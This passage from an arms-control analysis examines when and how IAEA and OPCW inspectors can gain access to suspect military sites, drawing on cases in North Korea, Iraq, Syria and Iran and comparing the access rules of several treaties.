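In practice, particles cluster, so a few swipes can easily miss a contaminated patch. Syria's complaint that one sample had three particles and four had none suggests this kind of clustering. The state also doesn't know how many particles remain, which is why Rauf's word "confidently" matters. A government that thinks it has removed 99.9 percent may have removed only 99 percent. Even a 40 percent chance of being caught might deter it from using the site.

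Heinonen and Albright made the stronger argument about small sites, but a shorter deadline would not have solved the problem they raised. A crew that can clean a room in three weeks may also manage it in one, and it could start when the IAEA first asked for an explanation, before the 24 days began. For an enrichment plant, however, a few extra weeks would probably make little difference.

### Work that leaves no nuclear traces

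The calculation assumes that there was uranium to find. Many steps in developing a weapon need none:

| Activity | Would swipes find nuclear traces? |
|---|---|
| Enriching uranium | Yes, usually both enriched and depleted particles |
| Converting ore or making uranium metal | Yes, though the uranium may be natural and harder to interpret |
| Testing a uranium neutron source | Possibly; the amounts are small and a chamber may contain them |
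| Testing explosives around a tungsten core | No |
| Developing detonators | No |
| Making centrifuge parts | No, unless someone tests them with uranium gas or brings in contaminated equipment |
| Computer modeling of a bomb | No |

Swipes can also reveal traces of explosives or unusual metals, but a military site can contain those for ordinary reasons. Inspectors therefore need documents, equipment records and interviews to check most of the work that Section T of the nuclear deal restricts, and Moniz's argument does not apply to it.

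Centrifuge work is a partial exception because nobody can know that a centrifuge enriches uranium until they feed uranium into it. Iran could make rotors without uranium, and it told the IAEA in 2003 that it had tested some without uranium at a Tehran university. A program could leave no uranium at its other workshops, but it would still contaminate the one where it tested enrichment, and inspectors would have to know where that site is to sample it.

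Routine sampling at declared sites can also detect quite small experiments. In 2008 and 2009 inspectors found unexplained particles at a small research reactor near Damascus that was unrelated to the building at Dair Alzour. Syria first blamed laboratory reference materials or a transport container, but samples did not support either explanation. It then admitted to preparing tens of grams of a uranium compound at the reactor without reporting it. Unlike at Dair Alzour, inspectors could return to the reactor regularly, so they took more samples after each inadequate explanation.

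### Reading a negative result

The strength of a clean swipe sample as evidence depends on how many uranium particles would remain at a guilty site. In the invented example, an innocent site always produces a negative result. A guilty site with 100 particles left does so only about once in 170 attempts, so a clean sample there should greatly reduce suspicion. With only 10 particles left, a guilty site produces a negative result 60 percent of the time, so a clean sample should hardly reduce suspicion. If the suspected work used no uranium, a clean sample should not reduce suspicion at all.

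Before interpreting a negative result, inspectors need to know what the activity would have left behind, what has happened to the building since, and how freely they could take samples. A clean result from an intact hall where Iran was suspected of running hundreds of centrifuges would be good evidence that it had not. Clean soil samples from Lavisan-Shian were weaker evidence because the laboratory in question no longer existed.

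Cleaning can also be evidence, though it is less specific than a uranium particle. A government may clear a military site to protect conventional military secrets or to renovate its buildings. The evidence is stronger when the work starts right after a request for access, concentrates on the suspect spot and has no documented ordinary purpose. Shortly after the IAEA asked to see the three other Syrian sites in 2008, satellite images showed landscaping and the removal of large containers there. The agency wrote that this "may be unrelated" to Dair Alzour. All three sites later proved to be connected to the reactor, although inspectors found many uranium particles at only one.

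Alterations are most revealing when inspectors can compare them with the state's explanation. Syria claimed that the pumps at Dair Alzour supplied a civilian water treatment plant 5 kilometers away. The IAEA found that the pumps had no connection to that plant before the bombing. Afterwards, Syria removed parts of the pipe that had carried water from the destroyed building back to the river and installed a new pipe to the treatment plant. The agency knew that Syria had rebuilt the site to match its explanation because it had earlier images.

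## What evidence should justify a demand to inspect a military site?

The IAEA should be able to enter a military site on evidence well short of proof, because any proof is usually inside. But it should have a specific suspicion about a specific place and have checked that suspicion against a second, independent source. The agreements with Iran require less than this, although in practice the agency has often needed more.

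### The written thresholds

The written rules allow a special inspection when information is inadequate, access under the Additional Protocol when there is a question or inconsistency about the state's declaration, and access under the nuclear deal when there is a "basis for such concerns."

All three thresholds concern what the IAEA doesn't know, and none sets a standard of proof. American police must convince a judge that they have "probable cause" to get a search warrant, but the IAEA decides for itself whether its grounds are good enough to ask for access. The nearest thing to a standard is in Resolution 2231, where the UN Security Council asked the Director General to report to the Council and the Board if he had "reasonable grounds to believe" that there was a problem with Iran's commitments. That wording doesn't govern requests for access.

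The agreements rule out some requests. Article 4 of the Additional Protocol, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, bars the IAEA from "mechanistically or systematically" checking a state's declarations and from drawing conclusions about a question before the state has had a chance to answer. These rules prevent inspectors from working through a list of army bases, but they do not specify how strong the evidence for an inspection must be.

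### What counts as evidence, and who can see it

The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) divides the agency's information into what the state reports, what inspectors find, and everything else. The first two categories make up the great majority, including about 700,000 accounting entries a year. The state has reported nothing about an undeclared military site, and inspectors have probably never visited it, so the first lead usually comes from the third category.

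| Evidence | Main weakness | Can the IAEA show it to the accused state? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Cannot show what happens indoors | Yes, if they are commercial; spy satellite images may reveal what the satellite can see |
| Procurement records | Much equipment has ordinary uses too | Often, but a supplier's name may expose an informant |
| Internal documents | Someone may have forged or selected them | In part; a full copy may reveal who leaked it |
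| Defectors and other witnesses | They may misremember, exaggerate or lie | Rarely, because small details can identify them |
| Environmental samples | May not show who used the material, or when | Yes, because the IAEA collected them |

Intelligence from a member state can include any of these, often with the source removed. The IAEA says that such third-party information is a very small part of what it holds, and that some has proved accurate while some has lacked credibility.

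To judge a claim, specialists assess its source and look for technical errors. A team responsible for the country then compares the claim with everything else the agency knows. For example, staff can compare a state's reported depleted uranium with a database of radiotherapy centers, whose machines may use it as shielding. If a sample result conflicts with a declaration, they first look for a mislabeled sample, a laboratory error or contamination. When they follow up a third party's claim, they always approach the state first.

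Corroboration only works if the sources are independent. Two intelligence services may pass on the same document, or a witness may have read the publication that seems to confirm their account, as Kelley suspected in the dispute over the Parchin vessel.

The IAEA can often protect a source by showing the state different evidence for the same suspicion. If an informant points to a building, the agency can buy images of it from one of about 20 commercial suppliers and ask Iran about those. It can also name the suspected activity without revealing who reported it. Disclosing more helps a guilty state decide what to clean, but disclosing too little leaves an innocent state unable to answer. For that reason, Iran's complaint in the Parchin case about documents it had not seen was partly fair. The agency should at least disclose enough for the state to rebut the allegation, even if it withholds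 how it learned of the activity.

### North Korea, 1993

North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. It let inspectors sample the plutonium and the waste. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of conversations about the period from the US national laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official recalls that the North Koreans did not know how much the samples would reveal.

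North Korea's plutonium and waste did not match. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, compared them to two gloves from different pairs. The IAEA (1993) told the Security Council that North Korea must have more plutonium than it had declared, though the analysis could not show whether the excess was grams or kilograms. There should also have been more waste. Separating a kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste, which is much harder to hide than the metal.

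The agency took an interest when a third party supplied information about possible waste sites at the Yongbyon nuclear center. Officials visited two places in September 1992 and ruled one out. At the other, they saw what looked like a one-story building containing military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. Pictures from that fall showed another suspected waste site being covered with earth and planted with trees and shrubs. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) identifies the two places as Building 500 and the Old Waste Site.

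North Korea objected that both sites were military and that the IAEA had used information from a third party. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency replied that it could not ignore the information because its own samples had already cast doubt on North Korea's declaration. The agency formally requested a special inspection on February 9, 1993. Later that month, the Board looked at the satellite pictures in a closed session and, without a vote, called on North Korea to open the two sites. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On April 1, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance.

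Blix told the Council that a state could not keep inspectors out by calling a site military if there was "prima facie evidence" that the site was relevant to safeguards. That standard, evidence that is sufficient unless someone rebuts it, is clearer than anything in the agreements. The evidence met it because the samples showed that waste was missing and the pictures, from a separate source, showed where it might be. The evidence persuaded the Board but did not get inspectors into either site.

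### Iraq, 2002 and 2003

In Iraq the IAEA did not need to justify its choice of sites, because the Security Council had given it the right to inspect any place it considered necessary, without notice. According to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), inspectors carried out 237 inspections at about 148 locations between November 2002 and March 17, 2003. They chose some because of Iraq's past work and others because of remote monitoring or information from other governments. Iraq let them into every place they asked to see, including presidential compounds and private homes.

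By January 2003, UN inspectors in Iraq had visited 13 "facilities of concern" named by American and British intelligence and reported no sign of a revived weapons program, according to the Associated Press' *Inspectors have covered CIA's sites of 'concern'*. The IAEA also inspected every building that satellite images showed as new or modified in the previous four years, and found no banned nuclear work.

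Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which some governments thought were for centrifuges. *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* describes how the IAEA used design documents, committee minutes and interviews to trace the tubes to a rocket project. Several governments had also supplied documents about an alleged sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The agency compared their format, contents and signatures with letters from Niger's government and concluded that they were forgeries.

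When inspections in Iraq stopped on March 17, three days before the American-led invasion, the IAEA had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program but had not finished its review. The agency had repeatedly asked governments for information it could act on but had received only a limited amount. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* mentions allegations that governments had not shared everything they had. It also suggests that judgments of Iraq's compliance may have depended less on evidence than on what people assumed inspections could achieve.

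The experience in Iraq is a good reason to distrust intelligence, but also to let inspectors follow it up, since that is how the IAEA learned the leads were wrong. Blix, who by then led the UN's chemical, biological and missile inspectors, told the Security Council that visits to sites with no banned items had been useful in proving their absence. A mistaken lead did little harm in Iraq because the government, under threat of war, let inspectors in each time. In Iran, a single request could start months of dispute, so the IAEA has more reason to check a lead before acting on it.

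### Evidence from a hostile intelligence service

When Iran refused access in 2020, it argued that the documents behind the request were fabricated and that Israeli espionage could not lawfully justify an inspection. The IAEA's general position is that its experts assess the accuracy and credibility of third-party information just as they do for a state's own reports. It told the Board as early as 1991 that it used information member states had collected through national means.

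The IAEA can sometimes determine whether a document is forged, as it did in the Niger case, where it had genuine letters for comparison. Iran's government controls the genuine papers needed for a similar comparison, so the agency has to test the documents in other ways, such as by sampling the places they mention. The uranium particles at Varamin gave the agency grounds for its questions that did not depend on the documents, although they did not prove that every page was authentic.

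The argument that the IAEA should not use the archive because it was obtained unlawfully is weaker. Some courts exclude illegally obtained evidence to discourage the police from breaking the law. But the IAEA did not steal the archive, and ignoring it would probably not stop Israel from spying. Ignoring it would also leave the agency unable to ask about uranium that Iran had a duty to declare. The Additional Protocol requires a question or an inconsistency to justify access, but does not restrict where the underlying information comes from.

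Iran would have a better case if it argued that intelligence is selective. A government spies mainly on its enemies and decides what to hand over, and the IAEA can test only the documents it receives. A state with capable enemies will therefore face more questions than a state without them whose conduct is equally suspicious. This is a reason for the agency to look for innocent explanations and to demand more from the governments that supply tips, but not to discard the tips.

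### How far should one tip go?

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate sites host secret nuclear weapons work. An intelligence service flags 80 percent of those sites, but also 10 percent of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real weapons sites | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Innocent sites | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flagged sites, 40 are weapons sites, so a flagged site has about a 30 percent chance of being one. The tip makes the suspicion six times as likely to be true, but the site is still probably not a weapons site, because there are many more sites without weapons work that can be flagged by mistake.

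Whether a 30 percent probability justifies entry depends on how much worse it is to miss a weapons site than to enter an innocent one. If missing a weapons site is *r* times as bad, and a visit would certainly expose a real one, entry is worthwhile when the probability is above 1/(1 + *r*). If missing a site is twice as bad, the threshold is 33 percent and inspectors should stay out for now. The threshold falls to 17 percent if it is five times as bad, and to about 5 percent if it is 20 times as bad.

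A more intrusive visit raises the threshold because it does more harm if the site is innocent. A 10 percent chance of prohibited work might justify taking a few swipe samples in one hall, while a 30 percent chance might not justify searching a whole missile base. Delay also raises the threshold, because inspectors are less likely to find evidence once the state has had time to clean the site. If missing a violation is five times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold is 17 percent when inspectors are certain to find evidence of a violation, and 29 percent when they have only an even chance.

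An independent second source can make a large difference. Suppose satellite images show suspicious construction at 60 percent of real sites and 10 percent of innocent ones, and that these errors are unrelated to those in the intelligence. About 72 percent of flagged sites with suspicious construction would then be real. If the second source only repeats the first, the probability stays at 30 percent.

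The starting probability matters just as much. If only one candidate site in 1,000 is real, the original tip raises the probability to less than 1 percent. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as they were in Iraq, where all 13 sites named by intelligence turned out to be innocent. If each site had independently had a 30 percent chance of being real, the chance of that result would have been about 1 percent. More likely, the intelligence services shared a mistaken belief about Iraq as a whole, so their errors were not independent.

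For declared facilities, the IAEA aims for a 20, 50 or 90 percent chance of detecting a diversion, depending on the material and the type of inspection. Its 2014 document uses only more general terms for undeclared activity. That is sensible, since nobody knows the real share of sites with undeclared activity or the error rate of a foreign intelligence service. The calculation still helps show which assumptions a demand for entry depends on.

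### Fishing expeditions and impossible thresholds

States with military secrets worry about fishing expeditions, meaning searches without a specific suspicion. In the invented example, inspectors who visited sites that intelligence had not flagged would enter about 85 innocent sites for every guilty one. These visits would expose many ordinary military secrets and give governments good reason to refuse the next request.

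The threshold can also be set so high that only a guilty state could supply the evidence to meet it. If the IAEA had to prove that a hall contained a neutron source before entering it, a state could avoid detection simply by refusing entry. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2026 that proliferation persists because evidence is incomplete, obscured or poorly used, not because it is absent.

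Syria is the clearest example. In 2008 it refused to let inspectors see three places that member states had linked to the bombed reactor at Dair Alzour. *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* (Heinonen 2010), by the agency's former head of safeguards, argued that the circumstances clearly called for a special inspection and that the IAEA's reluctance was undermining its authority. The former official in the PNNL conversations traces this reluctance to an older concern that demanding a special inspection implied that the state was under suspicion. Inspectors did not take samples at the three places until 2024, when they found many particles of processed uranium at one of them. The 16-year delay was a much worse mistake than visiting some innocent buildings in Iraq.

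### From questions to entry

The IAEA can reduce both dangers by requiring more evidence for more intrusive steps. The following scale is consistent with the agreements, though none of them contains it.

| Step | Evidence that should be enough | Cost to an innocent state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A plausible lead about a place | Very low; the state need not consent | They show only the outside |
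| Questions | A specific claim that has passed a basic credibility check | Staff time and some embarrassment | They warn a guilty state |
| Sampling outside | A credible claim that the state has not answered adequately | A short visit near the site | Samples may miss indoor work, and cannot detect work without nuclear material |
| Entry | Two independent lines of evidence about the same place | Possible exposure of military secrets | It may come too late |

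Inspectors should obtain images of a site before they question the state about it, although diplomats may prefer to ask first. A picture taken before the state knows of the suspicion gives inspectors a baseline, so any later demolition becomes evidence. In North Korea, older pictures taken during construction revealed a hidden floor that officials had missed on their visit.

Sampling outside a military site is a reasonable compromise when a state has real secrets to protect, and the Additional Protocol already allows work at adjacent locations. But it works much better for a suspected uranium plant than for a laboratory that tests detonators, where inspectors would learn little from outside and might have to go straight from asking questions to entering the site.

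The IAEA should also request access without first questioning Iran when the delay would give Iran time to destroy evidence, as the Additional Protocol allows. Images of trucks removing equipment from a suspect hall would be a good reason to do so.

A refusal should also count as evidence, but its weight should depend on what the state refuses. An innocent government may have good reasons to keep foreigners out of a missile factory, but it has much less reason to also refuse every alternative, such as samples from the road outside or documents about the building.

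## How can inspectors check a military site without learning its secrets?

Inspectors looking for uranium in a missile factory don't need to see the missiles. Managed access relies on this difference between what inspectors need to know and what the host needs to hide. A cotton swipe can pick up uranium next to a covered machine, so managed access works well when inspectors are looking for a material. It works badly when the machine itself is the evidence, as a flash X-ray machine could be under Section T of the nuclear deal.

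The Additional Protocol lets Iran ask for managed access but does not list the methods. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, lists methods for its own inspections. Any member state can demand a challenge inspection, in which inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that checks compliance with the treaty, visit a suspect site in another member state. The treaty's Verification Annex, in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out what the host may conceal.

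### What each technique protects and what it could hide

Most of the following techniques appear in the annex. Each could also help a host that was cheating.

| Technique | Secret it protects | What a cheat could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Covering equipment | The design of a weapon or machine | A banned machine under the same kind of cover |
| Removing papers, switching off computers and displays | Plans and test data | Bomb modeling, or the records of a banned test |
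| Limiting routes and entrances | The layout and purpose of the rest of the base | Banned work in the next building |
| Letting inspectors choose a few rooms | Everything in the other rooms | A single banned workshop |
| Limiting what instruments or laboratories report | The composition of fuels, explosives and alloys | Work with a substance the test ignores |
| Measuring from outside | The whole interior | Small or well-contained experiments |
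| Having the host take samples or run the instrument | The interior, from foreign eyes | Samples from the wrong spot, or false readings |
| Admitting only one inspector | Details that only a larger team would notice | Anything outside that inspector's expertise |

A host that uses these measures must also give inspectors another way to answer their question. Under the annex, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that a covered object is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of the cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. Brazil's arrangement for the centrifuges at Resende was similar.

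Choosing rooms at random works best when a banned program is spread over many of them. If one of 20 rooms contains banned work and inspectors may pick five, they have a 25 percent chance of finding it. If three rooms do, the chance of finding at least one rises to 60 percent. But in a complex of 300 buildings with banned work in only one, five random picks would find it less than 2 percent of the time. When inspectors suspect a particular hall, as at Parchin, they need to be able to name it. They also have to watch all the doors until they finish, or the host can move things once it hears their choice.

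Limiting the analysis to protect the host's legitimate secrets can also hide violations. The annex lets the host restrict tests to chemicals on the treaty's lists and their breakdown products, which could protect the recipe for a rocket fuel. But the treaty bans any toxic chemical that a state intends to use as a weapon, even if it is not on a list, according to the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023). The United States has accused Iran of studying how to turn the sedative medetomidine into a weapon, according to FDD (2026). A test limited to the listed chemicals would not detect medetomidine.

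If a similar limit at Parchin had allowed laboratories to report only on uranium, the IAEA would not have received the sample results that undermined Iran's claim that the building was used to store chemicals.

When the host takes the samples, as Iran did at Parchin in 2015, inspectors have to rely on cameras and seals. The host worries that an inspector's electronic instrument records more than it displays, and inspectors worry that the host's instrument will display whatever the host wants. Inspectors could reduce both risks by bringing several identical instruments. The host would pick one for the measurement, and specialists from both sides would take another apart afterwards.

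### The chemical weapons clock

A government that demands a challenge inspection must explain its concern and provide the information behind it. At least 12 hours before inspectors arrive in the country, the OPCW's Director-General tells the accused state which site they want to see. The remaining deadlines start from the inspectors' arrival.

The two sides have 24 hours to agree on a perimeter, the line around the area to inspect. The host may propose a different line, which can keep inspectors farther away for a while, but it must enclose the whole area requested. The host must bring inspectors to the perimeter within 36 hours, even if the two sides still disagree, and the inspectors may use positioning equipment to check their location. If there is still no agreement after another 72 hours, the host's line becomes final.

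Inspectors must be inside the requested area within 108 hours of arriving in the country. They can then stay for up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees. With the minimum notice, the host has five days between learning the location and having to let them in, compared with the 24 days the nuclear deal allowed for resolving a concern.

Inspectors allowed into the area still negotiate with the host over how much they may see in each place, and they aren't guaranteed access to every room. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access" consistent with its constitution. It may take measures to protect national security, but may not use them to conceal a violation.

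The most useful part of the procedure is the monitoring that takes place while the two sides argue. Starting 12 hours after the inspectors arrive, the host must record every vehicle that leaves the site. Once inspectors reach the perimeter, they can photograph the exits, keep their own traffic logs and check departing vehicles, although the host may limit how much of a vehicle's interior they see. They can also take air, soil, wipe and wastewater samples in a strip up to 50 meters wide outside the fence.

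A host could still remove something small. With the minimum notice, it has a full day before it must record traffic, and up to two days before inspectors start watching the exits themselves. Inspectors may not search people or private cars leaving the site. Someone could easily carry out a few grams of uranium this way, but not a 200-tonne steel vessel, the size Kelley estimated for the one at Parchin. The nuclear deal's access procedure had no exit monitoring, so Iran could have spent the 24 days moving equipment out.

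### A vote to stop and a vote to start

The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the treaty article on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires three-quarters of all members, or 31, to vote against the inspection. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. UNIDIR notes that the Council's other substantive decisions need only a two-thirds majority.

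The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the opposite default, under which an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council approve it. Any member state may request an inspection to find out whether someone has set off a nuclear explosion. Counting from the request, the council must decide within 96 hours and inspectors must reach the country within six days, according to the treaty text published by the CTBTO (2023), the treaty's organization.

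This difference matters most when many governments abstain, because abstentions help the inspectors under the chemical weapons rule and the accused state under the test-ban rule. Suppose that 40 percent of each council supports an inspection, 40 percent opposes it and the rest abstain. In the chemical weapons council, about 16 members would vote to stop the inspection, far short of the 31 needed, so it would go ahead. In the test-ban council, about 20 would vote to start it, ten short of the 30 needed, so the inspection would not take place.

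There is some reason for the test-ban treaty's greater caution. Its inspectors may stay for 60 days, and the Council can add up to 70 more, whereas a challenge inspection lasts half a week at one site. An inspection needs the Council's approval to start, but after the inspectors report, within 25 days of that approval, it continues unless a majority of the Council votes to end it. Drilling, which is especially intrusive, needs another majority vote in favor.

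Both treaties include measures to discourage harassment. The OPCW's Council can consider making a government pay for an abusive request. The test-ban Council can also suspend an offending government's right to request inspections or sit on the Council. Test-ban requests must be based on data from the treaty's monitoring stations or on technical information that a state has gathered lawfully, such as satellite images, so a stolen archive would probably not be enough.

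The nuclear deal required a vote to proceed with an inspection, so Iran, Russia and China could block one once the United States had left. Those three governments could not have done so if the deal had required five votes to stop an inspection. The negotiators did require a vote to stop snapback, the return of UN sanctions. This made it easy to punish Iran for refusing an inspection, but getting inspectors into a building remained difficult.

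### Diplomats at Iraq's presidential sites

The United Nations dealt with Iraq's objections to inspections by changing who accompanied the inspectors. In December 1997, Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz told Richard Butler, the head of UNSCOM, that eight presidential complexes with more than 1,000 buildings were "absolutely off-limits", the news agency IPS reported. UNSCOM, the UN commission responsible for dismantling Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programs, wanted to search the complexes for documents and computer data, according to Diamond and Leklem's *Iraq Strikes New Deal On Inspections at Special Sites*.

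With American-led air strikes possibly days away, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and Aziz signed a memorandum on February 23, 1998. In it, Iraq promised "unconditional and unrestricted access", and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's concerns about its security, sovereignty and dignity. For the eight complexes, Annan would appoint senior diplomats to a special group with experts from UNSCOM and the IAEA. A United Nations (1998) briefing three days later acknowledged "some misunderstanding" about the arrangement, and the United States worried about the special group's role.

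Diplomats can witness how inspectors behave and calm arguments at the gate. This helps address a government's complaints about humiliation, and perhaps about spying. It does less to protect secrets, because an expert who reads a sensitive document still learns what it contains.

The delay probably hurt the search more than the diplomats could. Iraq had more than two months between Aziz's warning and the memorandum, and papers and hard disks are easy to move. Butler could fairly say that no site was still closed, but inspectors had little reason to expect the files to still be there.

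The four procedures compare as follows:

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear test ban | Iraq's presidential sites, 1998 | JCPOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may demand entry | Any member state | Any member state | UN and IAEA inspectors | Only the IAEA |
| Who may block it | 31 of 41 Council members, by voting against it | 22 of 51 Council members, by not voting for it | Nobody on paper | 4 of 8 Joint Commission members, by not voting for it |
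| Time to entry | 12 hours' notice, then up to 108 hours | Inspectors arrive within 6 days of the request | "Immediate", after a three-month standoff | Up to 24 days, and entry not guaranteed |
| Permitted limits | Covers, dark screens, random choice of rooms, restricted analysis | The host may restrict access but must try to prove compliance another way | Diplomats accompany inspectors | Iran may propose "alternative means" |
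| Record | No requests | Practice only; the treaty is not in force | Iraq agreed under threat of air strikes | Apparently never used |

### Why governments have not used challenge inspections

The chemical weapons procedure is, on paper, the strongest of the three procedures in the treaties and the nuclear deal. But no member state requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and FDD reported in February 2026 that there had still been no requests. According to FDD, governments fear a refusal, which would show that the OPCW is powerless, or a retaliatory inspection of their own sites.

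A request for a challenge inspection needs no votes in favor, so the voting rule can't be the obstacle. The bigger problem is probably that a government has to make the accusation itself, because OPCW staff can't request one, however suspicious they are. The IAEA can request access on its own authority, as it did at Varamin and "Marivan" in 2020, so no government had to risk retaliation by making the request. The nuclear deal's rule that only the IAEA could request access was therefore more useful than its critics assumed.

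Governments have preferred to invite the OPCW to investigate incidents at home. It has done this in countries including Germany, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. These visits avoid the hard part of a challenge inspection, because the host wants the inspectors there.

Years without a request have also left practical details unsettled. The OPCW reported that by the end of May 2025, 51 member states had not named a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had provided no information about the radio frequencies inspectors could use. Someone would have to settle these details within a 108-hour time limit. The organization was also missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid its dues, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026).

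### What practice inspections have found

The largest practice inspections have been for the nuclear test ban. In 2008, 39 inspectors searched part of the former Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan for signs of an explosion in an imaginary country called Arcania. The people playing its government closed certain areas on grounds of "national security", according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that followed the exercise. Inspectors had to get their agreement for each helicopter flight, and bad weather caused further delays.

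A 2014 exercise in Jordan tested whether a team could find a small target in a very large area. In a test-ban inspection, up to 40 inspectors search 1,000 square kilometers (Labak, Chiappini and colleagues, 2016). The team began with satellite images and archives, then flew over the area, set up earthquake sensors and measured radiation on the ground. This narrowed the search to a little over 20 places, according to Global Issues' *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014). At one of them, inspectors detected radioactive traces of a simulated explosion and found matching signs underground. John Walker, who led the evaluation, gave a preliminary verdict that the exercise had succeeded "on its own terms" and improved on the one in 2008, IPS reported.

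A third exercise began in Namibia on October 10, 2026 and was due to end on November 20. About 250 experts took part, with 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Hartman (2026) reported in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* that teams searched about 900 square kilometers for sites the organizers had planted.

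These exercises are good evidence that inspectors can narrow a wide area down to the right spot by using the least intrusive methods first. They are much weaker evidence that this would work at an active military base, because the teams searched open country and the people playing the host had no real weapons to protect and no military superiors to answer to.

The OPCW trains its inspectors for a situation closer to inspecting a suspect laboratory, though training can't show whether a government would let them in. In May 2025, 13 inspectors practiced reconnaissance, sampling and custody of samples in Slovakia, in challenge-inspection scenarios with real chemical agents. Eighteen attended a course on negotiating, which they would need to do in the first 108 hours.

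### Secrecy against verification

Israel shares Iran's concern about inspectors at sensitive sites. Israel, which supplied much of the evidence behind the IAEA's requests in Iran, signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 but has never ratified it, partly because another member could demand a challenge inspection at its nuclear facilities, according to FDD.

The fear of espionage is reasonable because an inspector can memorize a room, and the chemical weapons rules let the accusing government send an observer who may contact its embassy throughout the visit. The rules also protect the host, which may refuse the observer, though the inspection report will record the refusal. The team may not include citizens of the accusing state, inspectors may not keep irrelevant material, and the host can ask them to remove confidential information from the report before it circulates.

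Iran has also objected that an inspection could help an enemy choose targets. Satellites already show where buildings are, but an inspector might learn which rooms matter or how thick the walls are. Limiting inspectors' routes and instruments reduces that risk but does not remove it. Opening one base also sets a precedent that will make it harder for a government to refuse access to the next. Inspection procedures can limit the precedent by tying each visit to a named place, a stated suspicion and a fixed number of hours, as the chemical weapons rules do.

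Exempting military sites would defeat the purpose of inspections. The government decides what counts as military, so it could exempt any workshop by calling it a base. If it wanted to cheat, it could do the work at exempt sites, so clean results from every civilian site would be less reassuring.

The need for verification outweighs the need for secrecy in deciding whether inspectors may enter a site, but not in deciding what they may see inside. A host can reasonably cover a missile, turn off a screen and keep inspectors to an agreed route if they can still take swipe samples where they need to. For the equipment in Section T, though, Iran would have to show inspectors some real military hardware, because they can't tell, for example, whether a high-speed camera is suitable for developing a nuclear device while it is covered.

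## How did air strikes on Iran change the dispute over access?

On June 13, 2025, Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran, which the United States joined. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be running, all declared to the IAEA. Iran has since kept inspectors out of every bombed site, so the dispute over access now includes its most important declared plants. Iran also has a new argument, that anything inspectors learn may help an enemy choose the next target. Managed access does little to address this concern, because covering equipment hides its design but not the building's location.

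### The 2025 law and the Cairo understanding

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in late June 2025 under a new law. It cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Accounts of the law's scope differ. The Iranian news agency IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran* describes it as halting only cooperation "beyond NPT safeguards" until the protection of Iran's nuclear facilities is assured. On that reading, the law gives Iran no grounds for closing declared plants to inspectors, since the safeguards agreement covers them, but Iran closed the bombed ones.

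On September 9, 2025, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an understanding in Cairo. Grossi said it covered procedures for inspections and notifications after the attacks (Ahmadova, 2025, *IAEA urges Iran to allow full verification of nuclear material*). By November 19, inspectors had visited many of the facilities that were not hit but had not entered any of the bombed ones, Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2025).

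The next day the Board passed a resolution telling Iran to comply with its safeguards agreement "fully and without qualification", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The British ambassador had said that the resolution imposed no new obligations on Iran. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that the attacks had caused the situation (Najafi (2025), *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*). Araghchi then declared the Cairo understanding terminated. The understanding had restored access to the sites where Iran had least reason to object, but not to the most important ones.

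### Snapback and the end of the nuclear deal

The JCPOA ended the same autumn. Britain, France and Germany had started snapback in August, and six earlier UN resolutions returned in September. The 24-day access procedure ended with the deal, more than five years early.

On paper, inspectors gained a stronger right of access in exchange. Resolution 1929, one of the six, again obliges Iran to open any site the IAEA asks to see, without the Joint Commission's involvement or the 24-day process. But that resolution was also in force in 2012, when inspectors failed to get into Parchin.

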